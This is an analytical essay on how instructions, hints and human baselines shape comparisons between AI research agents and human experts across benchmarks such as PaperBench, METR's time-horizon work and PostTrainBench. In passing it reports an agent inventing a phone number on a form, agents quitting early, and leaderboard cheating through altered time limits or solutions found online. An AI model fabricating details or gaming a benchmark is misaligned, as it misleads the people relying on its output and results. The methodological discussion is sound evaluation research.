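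The experts' ideas were also guesses that they could not test and revise, whereas those in MLRC-Bench came from entries that had already done well. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault. On three of the seven faults, no expert idea improved the model without damaging its general abilities. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method relied on the same principle of training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure, so suggesting that principle would have given the agents an idea they were going to find anyway.

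### Saved time or borrowed skill

These results allow two interpretations of a score obtained with an approach suggestion. The suggestion may mostly save search time that a stronger agent will not need, in which case the score is a reasonable estimate of what later agents will do alone. Or it may supply the skill that agents lack, and then the score shows only that the agent can carry out somebody else's plan.

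The follow-up study is good evidence for the saved-time reading, at least on problems with a clear score. TasteVal, which tries to measure taste separately from programming skill, is also good evidence for it. The model under test plays a Researcher that chooses experiments and interprets the results but never writes experiment code. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, does the programming. The 24 human experts used for comparison worked with the same Coder, so differences in programming skill cannot explain the scores.

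Jaffe and Sherburn express research taste as a multiplier on computing time. If the best expert needs 20 hours on a graphics processor to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The benchmark has eight new AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one and had a multiplier of 2.3 on the other seven, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. On tasks like these, an agent from late 2026 probably doesn't need an expert to tell it what to try.

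TasteVal shows slower progress when it compares final scores regardless of how quickly the models reached them. By this measure, the models' scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The tasks are also easy to score and give quick feedback, which suits models that can run one experiment after another.

Agents look weaker when nobody supplies the problem. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven new papers on language processing and asked them to propose five small experiments per paper, predict the outcomes and rank the five by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent then tried to carry out all 415 experiments, and three models, two of them from the six under test, judged the results. The agents' first choices matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but there was no evidence that they did so more often than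 the first experiment each agent had written down.

The judges found 194 of the proposals sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. The agents also tended to have the same ideas. For one paper, all four of the larger models began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or as a team. Ranking five of its own ideas is a harder test for an agent than ruling out bad ones from a mixed list, since it has presumably discarded its worst ideas before writing any down. Even so, an evaluator who told these agents which of their five experiments to run would be making a choice they could not reliably make themselves. Kanke notes that METR found no evidence of four leading AI companies relying on agents to set research agendas.

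*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares agents' proposals with the research that people in the same field went on to publish. The agents largely agreed with the researchers about which directions mattered, but they seldom proposed the concrete approaches that people pursued, and their proposals tended to be weaker where they departed from human research. The agents in the shadow evaluations fit this pattern. Kirgis and colleagues found that they proposed directions close to those in the papers, then dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours. If agents can identify a promising direction but not a good approach, a suggestion that names a method supplies what they lack. Agreement with published work is an imperfect measure of taste, though, because a good approach that nobody pursued counts against the agent.

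MLRC-Bench supports neither reading, because its agents implemented ideas too poorly to show how much a good idea helps. AutoTrainess gives some support to the saved-time reading, but its rules contain so much engineering advice and so few ideas that it provides little evidence about taste.

The rest of the disagreement is probably due to how long a trial takes. In the follow-up study, training took about 30 minutes per method, and on weak-to-strong supervision it took under two hours. An agent that can make 150 attempts can succeed even if most of them fail. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow on faults that show up only in agents working for days, because judging each attempt would take a long run. If one trial in the invented task took the full ten hours, an agent picking at random would find the working approach 5% of the time, and one that could rule out half the list would find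 it only 10% of the time. The suggestion would then be worth 0.9 × q to the better agent and 0.95 × q to the worse one.

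## What should human experts and agents each be told for a fair comparison?

To claim that an agent does research as well as a person, evaluators need a human score, and that score depends on instructions too. People who get a clear brief, a good hint and a bonus for finishing will probably do better than people who get none of these. Information parity means giving human experts and agents the same task-relevant knowledge before comparing their scores. Handing both sides the same page of text is not enough, because they also differ in what they already know, whom they can ask and why they make an effort. On the invented ten-hour task of improving a small model at school mathematics, the differences might look like this:

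| What can differ | Example |
|---|---|
| Task text | The expert's brief explains the folders and the machine, and the agent's does not |
| Scoring rule | Only the agent knows that the final number must be exactly right |
| Hints | The evaluators suggest a method to the agent but not to the expert |
| Prior expertise | The expert has trained such models for years, while the agent's model has learned from thousands of papers about them |
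| Contact with organisers | The expert can email a question, and the agent has to guess |
| Practice | The evaluators tuned the scaffold on similar tasks, and the expert starts cold |
| Tools | The expert may or may not use a chatbot |
| Pay | The expert earns a bonus for speed |
| Sense of time | The expert knows from experience how much work fits into a day |

### Eight PhDs and o1

PaperBench, which tests the ability to reproduce machine learning papers, gave human experts and agents nearly the same text. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, after checking their CVs and giving them a technical test. The team collected three independent attempts at each of four papers. Participants received the same paper and clarifications as the agents, the same ban on looking at the original code, and usually the same type of graphics processor.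 Their instructions matched the agents' as closely as possible, with extra details about setting up the machine and what the researchers expected.

On three of the papers, the human baseline reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 reached 26.6%. The human attempt at the fourth paper ended after 24 hours. Some of the conditions favoured the people. They worked on the papers they felt most confident about. They could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the human score is for people with AI help. They also worked part-time over up to four weeks and logged only active work and the hours when their machine was running experiments, so they could also think about the paper in time that wasn't counted.

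The human figure is also a best of three. Starace and colleagues graded the three attempts at each paper after a week and let only the best one continue, whereas o1's figure is an average over repeated runs. In the published results for o1's 12-hour runs on all 20 papers, the average is 24.4%, but picking the best of three runs on each paper gives 29.8%. Treating o1 the same way as the people would probably close about a third of the 15-point gap.

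The result also depends on the time limit. o1 led at first, perhaps because the people were still trying to understand the paper, and they overtook it only after 24 hours. Under the 12-hour limit of the main agent runs, o1 would probably have scored higher than the people.

### Contractors with a bonus for speed

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, used human attempts to set the length of each task. It expresses an agent's ability as a "time horizon", the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. Most of the longer tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine learning research.

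The contractors were professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents and generally got "the same instructions and affordances", according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. It banned AI tools on HCAST but allowed them on RE-Bench, which may have raised the human scores there.

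The contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, so when a task went badly, they had an incentive to guess quickly or give up and start another. They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the two collections. Although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, their time horizon was about 1.5 hours when calculated the same way as a model's. Kwa and colleagues think this is artificially low, and they used only successful attempts to time the tasks.

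Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. If two people finish a task in three and five hours and two others give up after eight, the task counts as a little under four hours long. Kwa and colleagues think they may therefore be underestimating the models on long tasks. Human attempts that ended in giving up were left out, whereas the models' counted as failures, and premature abandonment explained half of the 32 failed o1 runs that the researchers read.

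Other biases make the models look better. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that top engineers, such as staff at AI companies, would have been faster than these contractors. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses an alternative horizon, based on where the success rates of the model and the contractors cross. According to an online discussion of the post, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be only 35.9 minutes if better incentives led people to do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks.

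### Borrowed human scores

Human baselines are expensive. The baselines for the METR paper took 2,529 hours, and one of its authors, commenting on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, put the cost at over $150,000. Many benchmarks therefore reuse existing human scores.

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) takes 75 past machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. It compares the agent's entry with the final human leaderboard and awards a medal if the entry would have ranked high enough. By default the agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor. Kaggle contestants usually have weeks or months, and they can read discussion forums, borrow code that rivals have shared, and see a provisional score after each submission.

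The agent has advantages too. Winners often publish their methods after a contest, and the agent's model may have learned from those write-ups. The agent can use software and pretrained models that did not exist when the contest ran. The test data may also differ, because the benchmark's creators had to split the data into new training and test sets. *MLEvolve* (2026), which presents an agent system, calls this setup a "direct comparison" with human competitors, but the contestants and agents had different information, tools and amounts of time.

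It's also unclear who the agent is competing with. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports that its system beat the median human entry on 51.56% of the tasks, and suggests that it can exceed "the majority of human machine learning researchers" on specific complex tasks. But many people on Kaggle are not researchers, and some enter casually and submit once or twice. Medals are a more demanding standard. When OpenAI built the benchmark, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different competitions.

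In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) take their human scores from published research. They chose five papers highlighted by leading 2025 conferences and deleted the new method from each paper's code. They checked by hand that no hint of the method remained, and put it back to confirm that the published scores were reproducible. The agent gets the research goal, the constraints, the code and the scores of older methods, and has up to 24 hours on one graphics processor to invent a better method. An agent running GPT-5 improved on the older methods in only one of 15 runs, but that run also beat the paper's own result.

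The paper's authors faced no 24-hour limit, and they could choose the problem and how to measure success. The benchmark also includes only projects that worked well enough to win recognition, so its human scores leave out failed attempts. Garikaparthi and colleagues call the published result a "soft upper bound", which is a better description than "human level". They report the agent's score divided by the published one, which can overstate an agent's progress. If an old method scores 80 and the new one 84, an agent that only matches the old method gets 95%.

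PostTrainBench uses the companies' official versions of its small models as its human baseline. On the benchmark's website, Rank and colleagues call these "not directly comparable" because the official training usually exceeded ten hours on one graphics processor. In their paper, they say that expert teams carry out official post-training using thousands of processor hours.

The companies, however, wanted assistants that could chat, reason, write code, handle many languages and behave safely, while the agents only had to do well on one named benchmark and could check their score as they went. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on the function-calling test, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Rank and colleagues conclude that agents can beat human engineering on narrow targets, but Google was not aiming only at function calling. An engineer with the agents' instructions,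 one graphics processor and ten hours would be a better comparison, but PostTrainBench has no such baseline.

### Reporting the differences

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, but most of its rules on human baselines would also suit research tasks. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should describe the test conditions, including the resources participants had, and any differences from the AI's test. If the human score is neither an average nor the same kind of figure as the model's, they should justify it. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and describe what they used instead.

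PaperBench meets most of these requirements. Starace and colleagues describe the recruitment, tools and hardware, and mention the extra instructions in a footnote. They compare the best of three human attempts with an agent's average score, but explain that they treat the best attempt as the "expert" score.

For research tasks, evaluators should also record how they paid people, whether either side had practised, and what each side knew about methods that work on the problem. If participants could ask questions, readers need to see the answers participants got. Publishing both sets of instructions in full would be the simplest way to show what each side was told.

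### The same words, different readers

An expert and an agent can learn different things from the same instructions. "Do not submit before the ten hours are up" corrects agents' common habit of submitting early, but an engineer hired for the day learns almost nothing from it, partly because the engineer's contract already covers it. METR's contractors gave up early when the pay made that sensible, so people may also need encouragement to persist, though it may come through their wages. The extra details about work expectations in PaperBench's human instructions probably served a similar purpose to the agents' instruction to use all their time, so deleting them to make the two texts identical could have made the comparison less fair.

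Another experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows how much background knowledge matters. They gave a few real tasks from one of METR's code projects to outside contractors and three AI models, and compared them with the project's maintainers. On the tasks they could compare, the contractors took five to eighteen times as long as the maintainers. One task, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. The models failed it in all 30 runs.

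Contractors often didn't know the project's tools and had to learn, for example, that DVC tracks versions of data. The models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of the project. If METR had added a page explaining the tools, the contractors would have finished sooner, and the models would have looked worse by comparison even though their own performance hadn't changed.

A hint about the method can have the opposite effect. In the earlier calculation, naming the one approach that works on the invented task took an agent that programs well from 27% to 90%. Suppose an expert programs equally well but would have tried that approach anyway 90% of the time. The success rates are then:

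| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 90% |
| Agent | 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% | 90% |

The one-sentence hint gives the agent something the expert learned over years of work. It adds only 9 points to the expert's success rate, so the gap between them disappears.

### Three kinds of fair comparison

Equal text means giving experts and agents the same brief and letting them use whatever they already know. This tests who would do the job better if given it today. METR's baselines are close to this, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little context could do in two hours. But the result depends on what the brief leaves out. If it doesn't explain the tools, it favours whoever already knows them.

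If human experts and agents had the same knowledge, a comparison would show which makes better use of it. Evaluators can't fully equalise knowledge, because they can't write down everything an expert knows, and they shouldn't try to. Giving the agent a list of every approach the expert would consider, ranked by promise, would remove much of what makes research difficult. It is more useful to give both the same facts about the test, such as the scoring rule, file layout, limits and permitted tools, without trying to equalise their knowledge of the field. If a participant asks the organisers what counts as a correct answer, the reply should also go into the agent's instructions.

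Evaluators could ask the expert and the agent to list the approaches they are considering before they start, to see what field knowledge each brings. A low score would then suggest a different weakness if the agent had listed the right method than if it had not.

Best preparation means helping each side do as well as it can. For agents, this includes a well-tuned scaffold and continuation prompts. For people, it means good pay, practice, their usual tools and a problem in their own specialty. This compares the best an agent can do with the best people can do, which is the comparison that matters most for safety decisions and forecasts. It is the most expensive option, and evaluators often prepare one side much better than the other. ResearchGym compares a day's work by an agent with the published results of successful research teams. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, nine agents that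 could invent new methods competed with two researchers who only tuned existing ones.

Evaluators can make more than one of these comparisons, but extra conditions are harder to add for people than for agents. An agent can attempt the same task with a bare prompt and then with a carefully tuned one, and it retains nothing from the first run if the evaluators clear its files. A person who has spent 48 hours on a paper can't start afresh, so each new set of instructions needs new participants.

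## When does a helpful instruction become part of the solution?

A fair brief, for an expert or an agent, includes the scoring rule but not the winning method. Many useful sentences, such as "most entrants overfit" or "try reinforcement learning", are harder to classify. Four tests are enough to decide most cases.

### Four tests

The generality test is whether the evaluators would use the same sentence on every task. METR uses nearly the same test to separate spurious failures from real limits. Not knowing today's date or how the tools work is a spurious failure, because adding the same text to every prompt would fix it.

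An instruction passes the source test if someone could write it without knowing the answer or how the scorer works. METR applies a similar test to an agent's bad habits, which count as spurious only if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct them. The American standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent obtains information beyond what the evaluators intended and what the realistic setting would offer, and solves the task with it. An agent that reads the winning method in its instructions has the same information as one that found it on a website.

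The possession test is whether a competent human entrant would know what the instruction says by the time work starts, from experience or from the brief. METR counts it as a task bug when people relied, perhaps without noticing, on a fact that narrows down the possible solutions and the agent had no access to it. Giving the agent that fact fixes the task.

The ablation test is an experiment. The evaluators remove the sentence and run the agent again, on this task and on others:

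> task-specific gain = gain on this task − average gain on the other tasks

Suppose "Do not submit early" adds 10 points on the invented school mathematics task and an average of 9 on other tasks. Only 1 point is then specific to mathematics. If "Train on step-by-step solutions from a stronger model" adds 15 points on the mathematics task and 2 on the others, 13 points are specific to mathematics, and the instruction probably contains part of the solution.

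Results on single tasks are noisy, so this test needs many runs. In PostTrainBench, where agents train small models into assistants, Rank and colleagues report a standard deviation of 13.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on writing Python functions. With three runs per version, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so a 15-point gain could easily be luck. For GPT-5.1 Codex Max on function calling, the standard deviation is 50.8 points and the standard error is about 41.

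### Ten instructions

The table applies the tests to ten sentences that evaluators might add to a research task. "Yes" always counts in the sentence's favour. The last column contains mostly forecasts, because evaluators have rarely run the ablation.

| Instruction | Same on every task? | Needs no knowledge of answer or scorer? | Would a competent entrant know it? | Helps on other tasks too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
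| "You have ten hours" | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the brief | Yes |
| "Do not submit before the time is up" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent tends to stop early |
| "An answer counts only if the final number is exactly right" | No | No | Yes, from the brief | No |
| "If the scoring script runs out of memory, lower this setting" | No | No | After one crash | No |
| "Spend two days exploring before you write" | On long projects | Yes | Roughly | Unknown |
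| "Most entrants overfit" | No | No | Would suspect it | Probably |
| "A much better result is possible" | No | No | If past records are public | Unknown |
| "Try reinforcement learning" | On some tasks | Yes | Yes | On some tasks |
| "Train on step-by-step solutions from a stronger model" | No | Only as a guess | Probably | On some tasks |
| "Use this optimizer with these settings" | No | No | Rarely | Unlikely |

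The time limit passes every test and the optimizer fails every one. The sentences in between show what each test misses.

The scoring rule fails the tests of generality, source and ablation, but leaving it out would only make the agent guess what the evaluators want. A task description consists of facts about one task, so it will always look suspicious on these tests. They are useful for sentences about how to do the work, not for sentences that define it. The advice about memory also fails, but it only helps the agent operate the evaluators' own software. Rank and colleagues include a similar note on the tasks whose scoring script needs it.

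Whether an instruction only defines the task or also gives away part of the solution depends on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* lists six tasks in one of its suites of AI research tests, and two of them have reinforcement learning in their names. Telling an agent to use reinforcement learning on those two would presumably give nothing away. In PostTrainBench, choosing the right training method is part of the agent's task.

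"Most entrants overfit" means that most people tuned their method so closely to the public data that it did badly on new data. Any machine learning course warns about overfitting in general, but only somebody who has seen the other entries can say that it happened in a particular contest. With this hint, the agent knows to distrust its public score on exactly the task where that matters. "Overfitting is a common mistake" would give the general warning without the inside information.

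An agent given the hint "A much better result is possible" learns that it can improve on a plateau, though the hint suggests no method. Prime Intellect gave its agents this information in the August speedrun tests. Human contestants could see the public records, so the hint passes the possession test there. An evaluator could not honestly give the same hint for a research question that nobody has answered.

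### Where the tests conflict

A generally worded instruction can still give agents information about a specific test. Kirgis and colleagues added the 48-hour exploration period and other lines of the prompt after pilot runs on the same two questions they used in the main runs. Advice to explore suits almost any research project, so it passes the generality test. But the researchers chose it because they had seen agents settle too early when working on these questions. If they had tried thirty general sentences and kept the ones that raised the score, those sentences would have given the agents information about the test. METR's solution is to develop such advice on separate practice tasks. Using the same questions for the pilot and main runs did little harm here, since the agents cut their exploration short anyway.

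METR would probably call the exploration period a "tradeoff", its term for a correction that works on one task but may cause trouble on another. Two days of exploring would help an agent that commits to an approach too early and hurt one that never commits. METR's guidelines allow evaluators to correct such faults during the test, or to correct them only on practice tasks and count any that remain as real limits. Two careful teams could therefore follow the guidelines and still give different instructions.

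The result of the possession test can change over time. Before the NanoGPT speedrun record that introduced the Muon optimizer, the hint "use Muon" would have given away an invention. Every contestant since then has been able to find Muon in the public scripts. An evaluator who reuses a task needs to ask again what a competent entrant knows.

The result of removing a hint depends on the agent. A hint that gives the method away adds nothing for an agent that would have chosen that method anyway, so an unchanged score does not prove that the hint was harmless.

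The most important test is where an instruction comes from. It becomes part of the solution when it steers the agent towards or away from an approach because somebody has already seen how that approach turns out. If someone who has never run the task suggests reinforcement learning, that is only a guess, and in PostTrainBench it might be a bad one. Only agents based on Claude models used reinforcement learning there, always as a second stage after training on examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its tasks, all with answers that a program can check, and scored 16.4 overall. Opus 4.6 used it on 3% and scored 23.2. Sonnet also had the best result of any agent on Python functions, but that came from a single run, and nobody has shown that reinforcement learning was the reason.

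A three-word instruction is a real hint if its writer has read the logs of fifty successful runs, but the same words from someone without that knowledge may not be. The agent sees identical text either way, so readers can judge the instruction only if the evaluators say what its writer knew.

### The rules that evaluators set

Rank and colleagues supply no predefined strategies and promise the agent "complete freedom in your approach". They still include a little working advice, such as testing on a sample of the questions to save time. They also give agents in Claude Code one extra sentence, the reminder to let every process finish. This sentence would fail a strict generality test because other agents never see it. But it describes the scaffold rather than the task, and METR allows evaluators to supply facts about how the scaffold works.

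Kirgis and colleagues gave no guidance specific to either research question, changed the scaffold only in ways that suit machine learning research generally, and documented every human intervention. The rule against specific guidance was a useful safeguard because one core team member, Stephan Rabanser, had co-written one of the two papers and knew its findings.

That rule did not cover the research questions, which came from the papers' authors. The background text for the question about TabPFN, a model for tables of data, explains why existing accuracy alarms fall short and lists four features of such models that a new detector could exploit, including very fast predictions. According to the text, a detector that ignores these features "is leaving signal on the table". This comes close to suggesting an approach, although the authors had set out not to hint at promising paths. The text fails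 the generality and source tests but probably passes the possession test, since a specialist would know these features. Even with this text, the agent did not succeed, and it ended up proposing an alarm based on the model's predictions alone.

The researchers logged three interventions. Two of them, repairing the scaffold and extending the deadline, gave the agents no advice about their papers. The third was a request for a more accessible rewrite, which the researchers made after finding the papers inscrutable. The request would suit any paper, but here it conveyed a judgement on the agents' work. One reviewer still called the writing "dense and heavily hedged".

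In the earlier experiment with a phone app, Kapoor and colleagues counted five interventions and classed four as unavoidable, either because Apple's rules required a person or because the infrastructure failed. The fifth was the agent's fault, as it had lost track of where its login details were. The researchers point out that calling a scaffold crash an infrastructure failure was a judgement call. A stricter evaluator would have counted two agent faults, so the log needs to include the reason for each intervention as well as the total.

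Public leaderboard rules focus more on equal treatment than on what the help contains. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the company that had altered its time limits resubmitted with the correct ones and came first again. In that case, enforcing equal limits changed the score's credibility more than the ranking. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* gives an agent zero for any attempt in which it finds the solution on the internet, and removes cheating submissions from the leaderboard.

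SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix bugs in real software, has one leaderboard that accepts any system, however elaborate its scaffold. Another, Bash Only, runs every model in the same minimal scaffold, so a difference in score is more likely to come from the model. Evaluators of research agents could likewise report results with any instructions allowed separately from results where every agent gets the same minimal instructions.

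### Three views on how much help to allow

Some evaluators want to give an agent as much help as possible, to find the upper limit of what it can do. Kapoor and colleagues favour this because they want early warning of new abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer's promise of similar help, which covers extra training on the ability under test, optimised prompts, teams of agents and whatever tools raise the score.

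The strongest objection is that enough help can make almost any agent succeed, and the score then measures the helpers. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that a single success under ideal conditions is weak evidence about the next attempt. In reply, they propose restricting human help to obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, recording each case, and reporting how often the agent succeeds for a given budget alongside its best result. This works well for a login page or a crashed machine, but less well for research, where deciding what to try next is the ability under test, so a hint about it can't count as removing an unrelated obstacle.

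Other evaluators would copy the instructions that real users write. NIST's definition of contamination refers to the realistic setting, and the shadow evaluations come close to such a setting. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test the case where researchers hand whole projects to agents, and a researcher doing that would explain which features of the model look promising. On this view, the TabPFN background text is a realistic brief.

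There is no typical user on whom to base a realistic prompt. A student may write one line, while a specialist writes a page and corrects the agent every hour. Users' habits also change as they learn what works, so a prompt that is realistic in January may be out of date by June. Evaluators can address this by testing several kinds of user and reporting the results for each. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) distinguishes malicious actors by their skill at drawing out a model's abilities, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. For research agents, two briefs might be enough, one from a newcomer and one from a specialist who hasn't seen the solution.

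A third group would allow only the task text, because they want to measure how much an agent does alone. PostTrainBench is the closest example. Its score is easy to interpret for anyone who plans to run hundreds of agents overnight with nobody there to help.

Feng and colleagues give the best argument against relying on the unaided score alone. They imagine one agent that can earn money by itself and another that can do so only if a user clicks "approve". A safety framework that tests only for unaided success would rate the second as much safer, although the risks are nearly the same. A program that types "continue" makes a similar difference to research agents that stop early. Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation therefore uses the unaided score only as a starting point.

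Measuring autonomy can also distort it, because an agent penalised for asking questions may guess instead. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, Kapoor and colleagues' agent invented one, and the researchers think their warning that avoidable help would be counted may have encouraged this.

These views conflict mainly when evaluators publish a single score. If they can test with only one set of instructions, the choice should depend on the decision the score will inform. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs the highest score the model can reach without hints from people who know the answer, while someone planning to leave agents unattended needs the score they get from the task text alone.

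### What a report of results should contain

The report should print the exact instructions, including the system prompt, any notes that appear only on some tasks and any sentence meant for a single scaffold. Rank and colleagues do this in an appendix, where the text takes up about a page. The Sonnet 4.5 system card has roughly a page for each task in its six-task suite, so a document like that would need an appendix or a separate file for the full wording.

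Besides the text of each piece of advice, readers need to know who wrote it, whether the writer had seen solutions, scores or earlier runs, and how many versions the evaluators tried, since keeping the best of several inflates the score.

The report should also give scores with and without each aid. Three aids, such as a continuation prompt, a timer and a method hint, can appear in eight combinations, but five versions cover most of what readers need: no aids, all three, and all three minus each one in turn. On PostTrainBench, running Claude Opus 4.6 once on all 28 tasks costs up to about $1,590 in model fees and hardware. Three runs of five versions would therefore cost up to about $24,000, compared with $38,000 for all eight. Removing aids one at a time also shows how much each adds when the others are present. A timer may do nothing for an agent that quits after two hours, but help a great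 deal once a continuation prompt keeps it working. The report should also include the number of runs and the spread of scores.

Finally, the report should list every message that reached the agent during the run. An invented log for the ten-hour task could look like this:

| Time | Sender | Reason | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:05 | Program | The agent stopped | "Take the next step" |
| 5:40 | Person | The machine crashed | "The computer has restarted, and your files are safe" |
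| 7:15 | Person | Read the agent's results | "Your filter is deleting correct answers" |

The message at 7:15 identifies a mistake for the agent, so evaluators should either exclude the run from the unassisted score or report it separately. Without the "reason" column, a reader might think the run was unassisted and had two technical interruptions.

Full logs let outsiders check such a list. Terminal-Bench requires them for every passing attempt, which is a sensible way to catch cheating, but judging whether the instructions were adequate also requires logs of failed attempts. METR asks evaluators to read every final run that scored below the maximum and describe what went wrong, since a missing fact about the scorer will show up in those runs.

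Publishing everything at once can make a task less useful for later evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues expect that future agents may find descriptions of their evaluations online, and if a model has trained on a published hint, its score without the hint no longer measures unassisted performance. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs for one of their two questions because the human paper was not yet public. Evaluators who want to reuse a task can publish the scores and standard instructions immediately, disclose that a hint exists and what kind it is, and release its wording when they retire the task.
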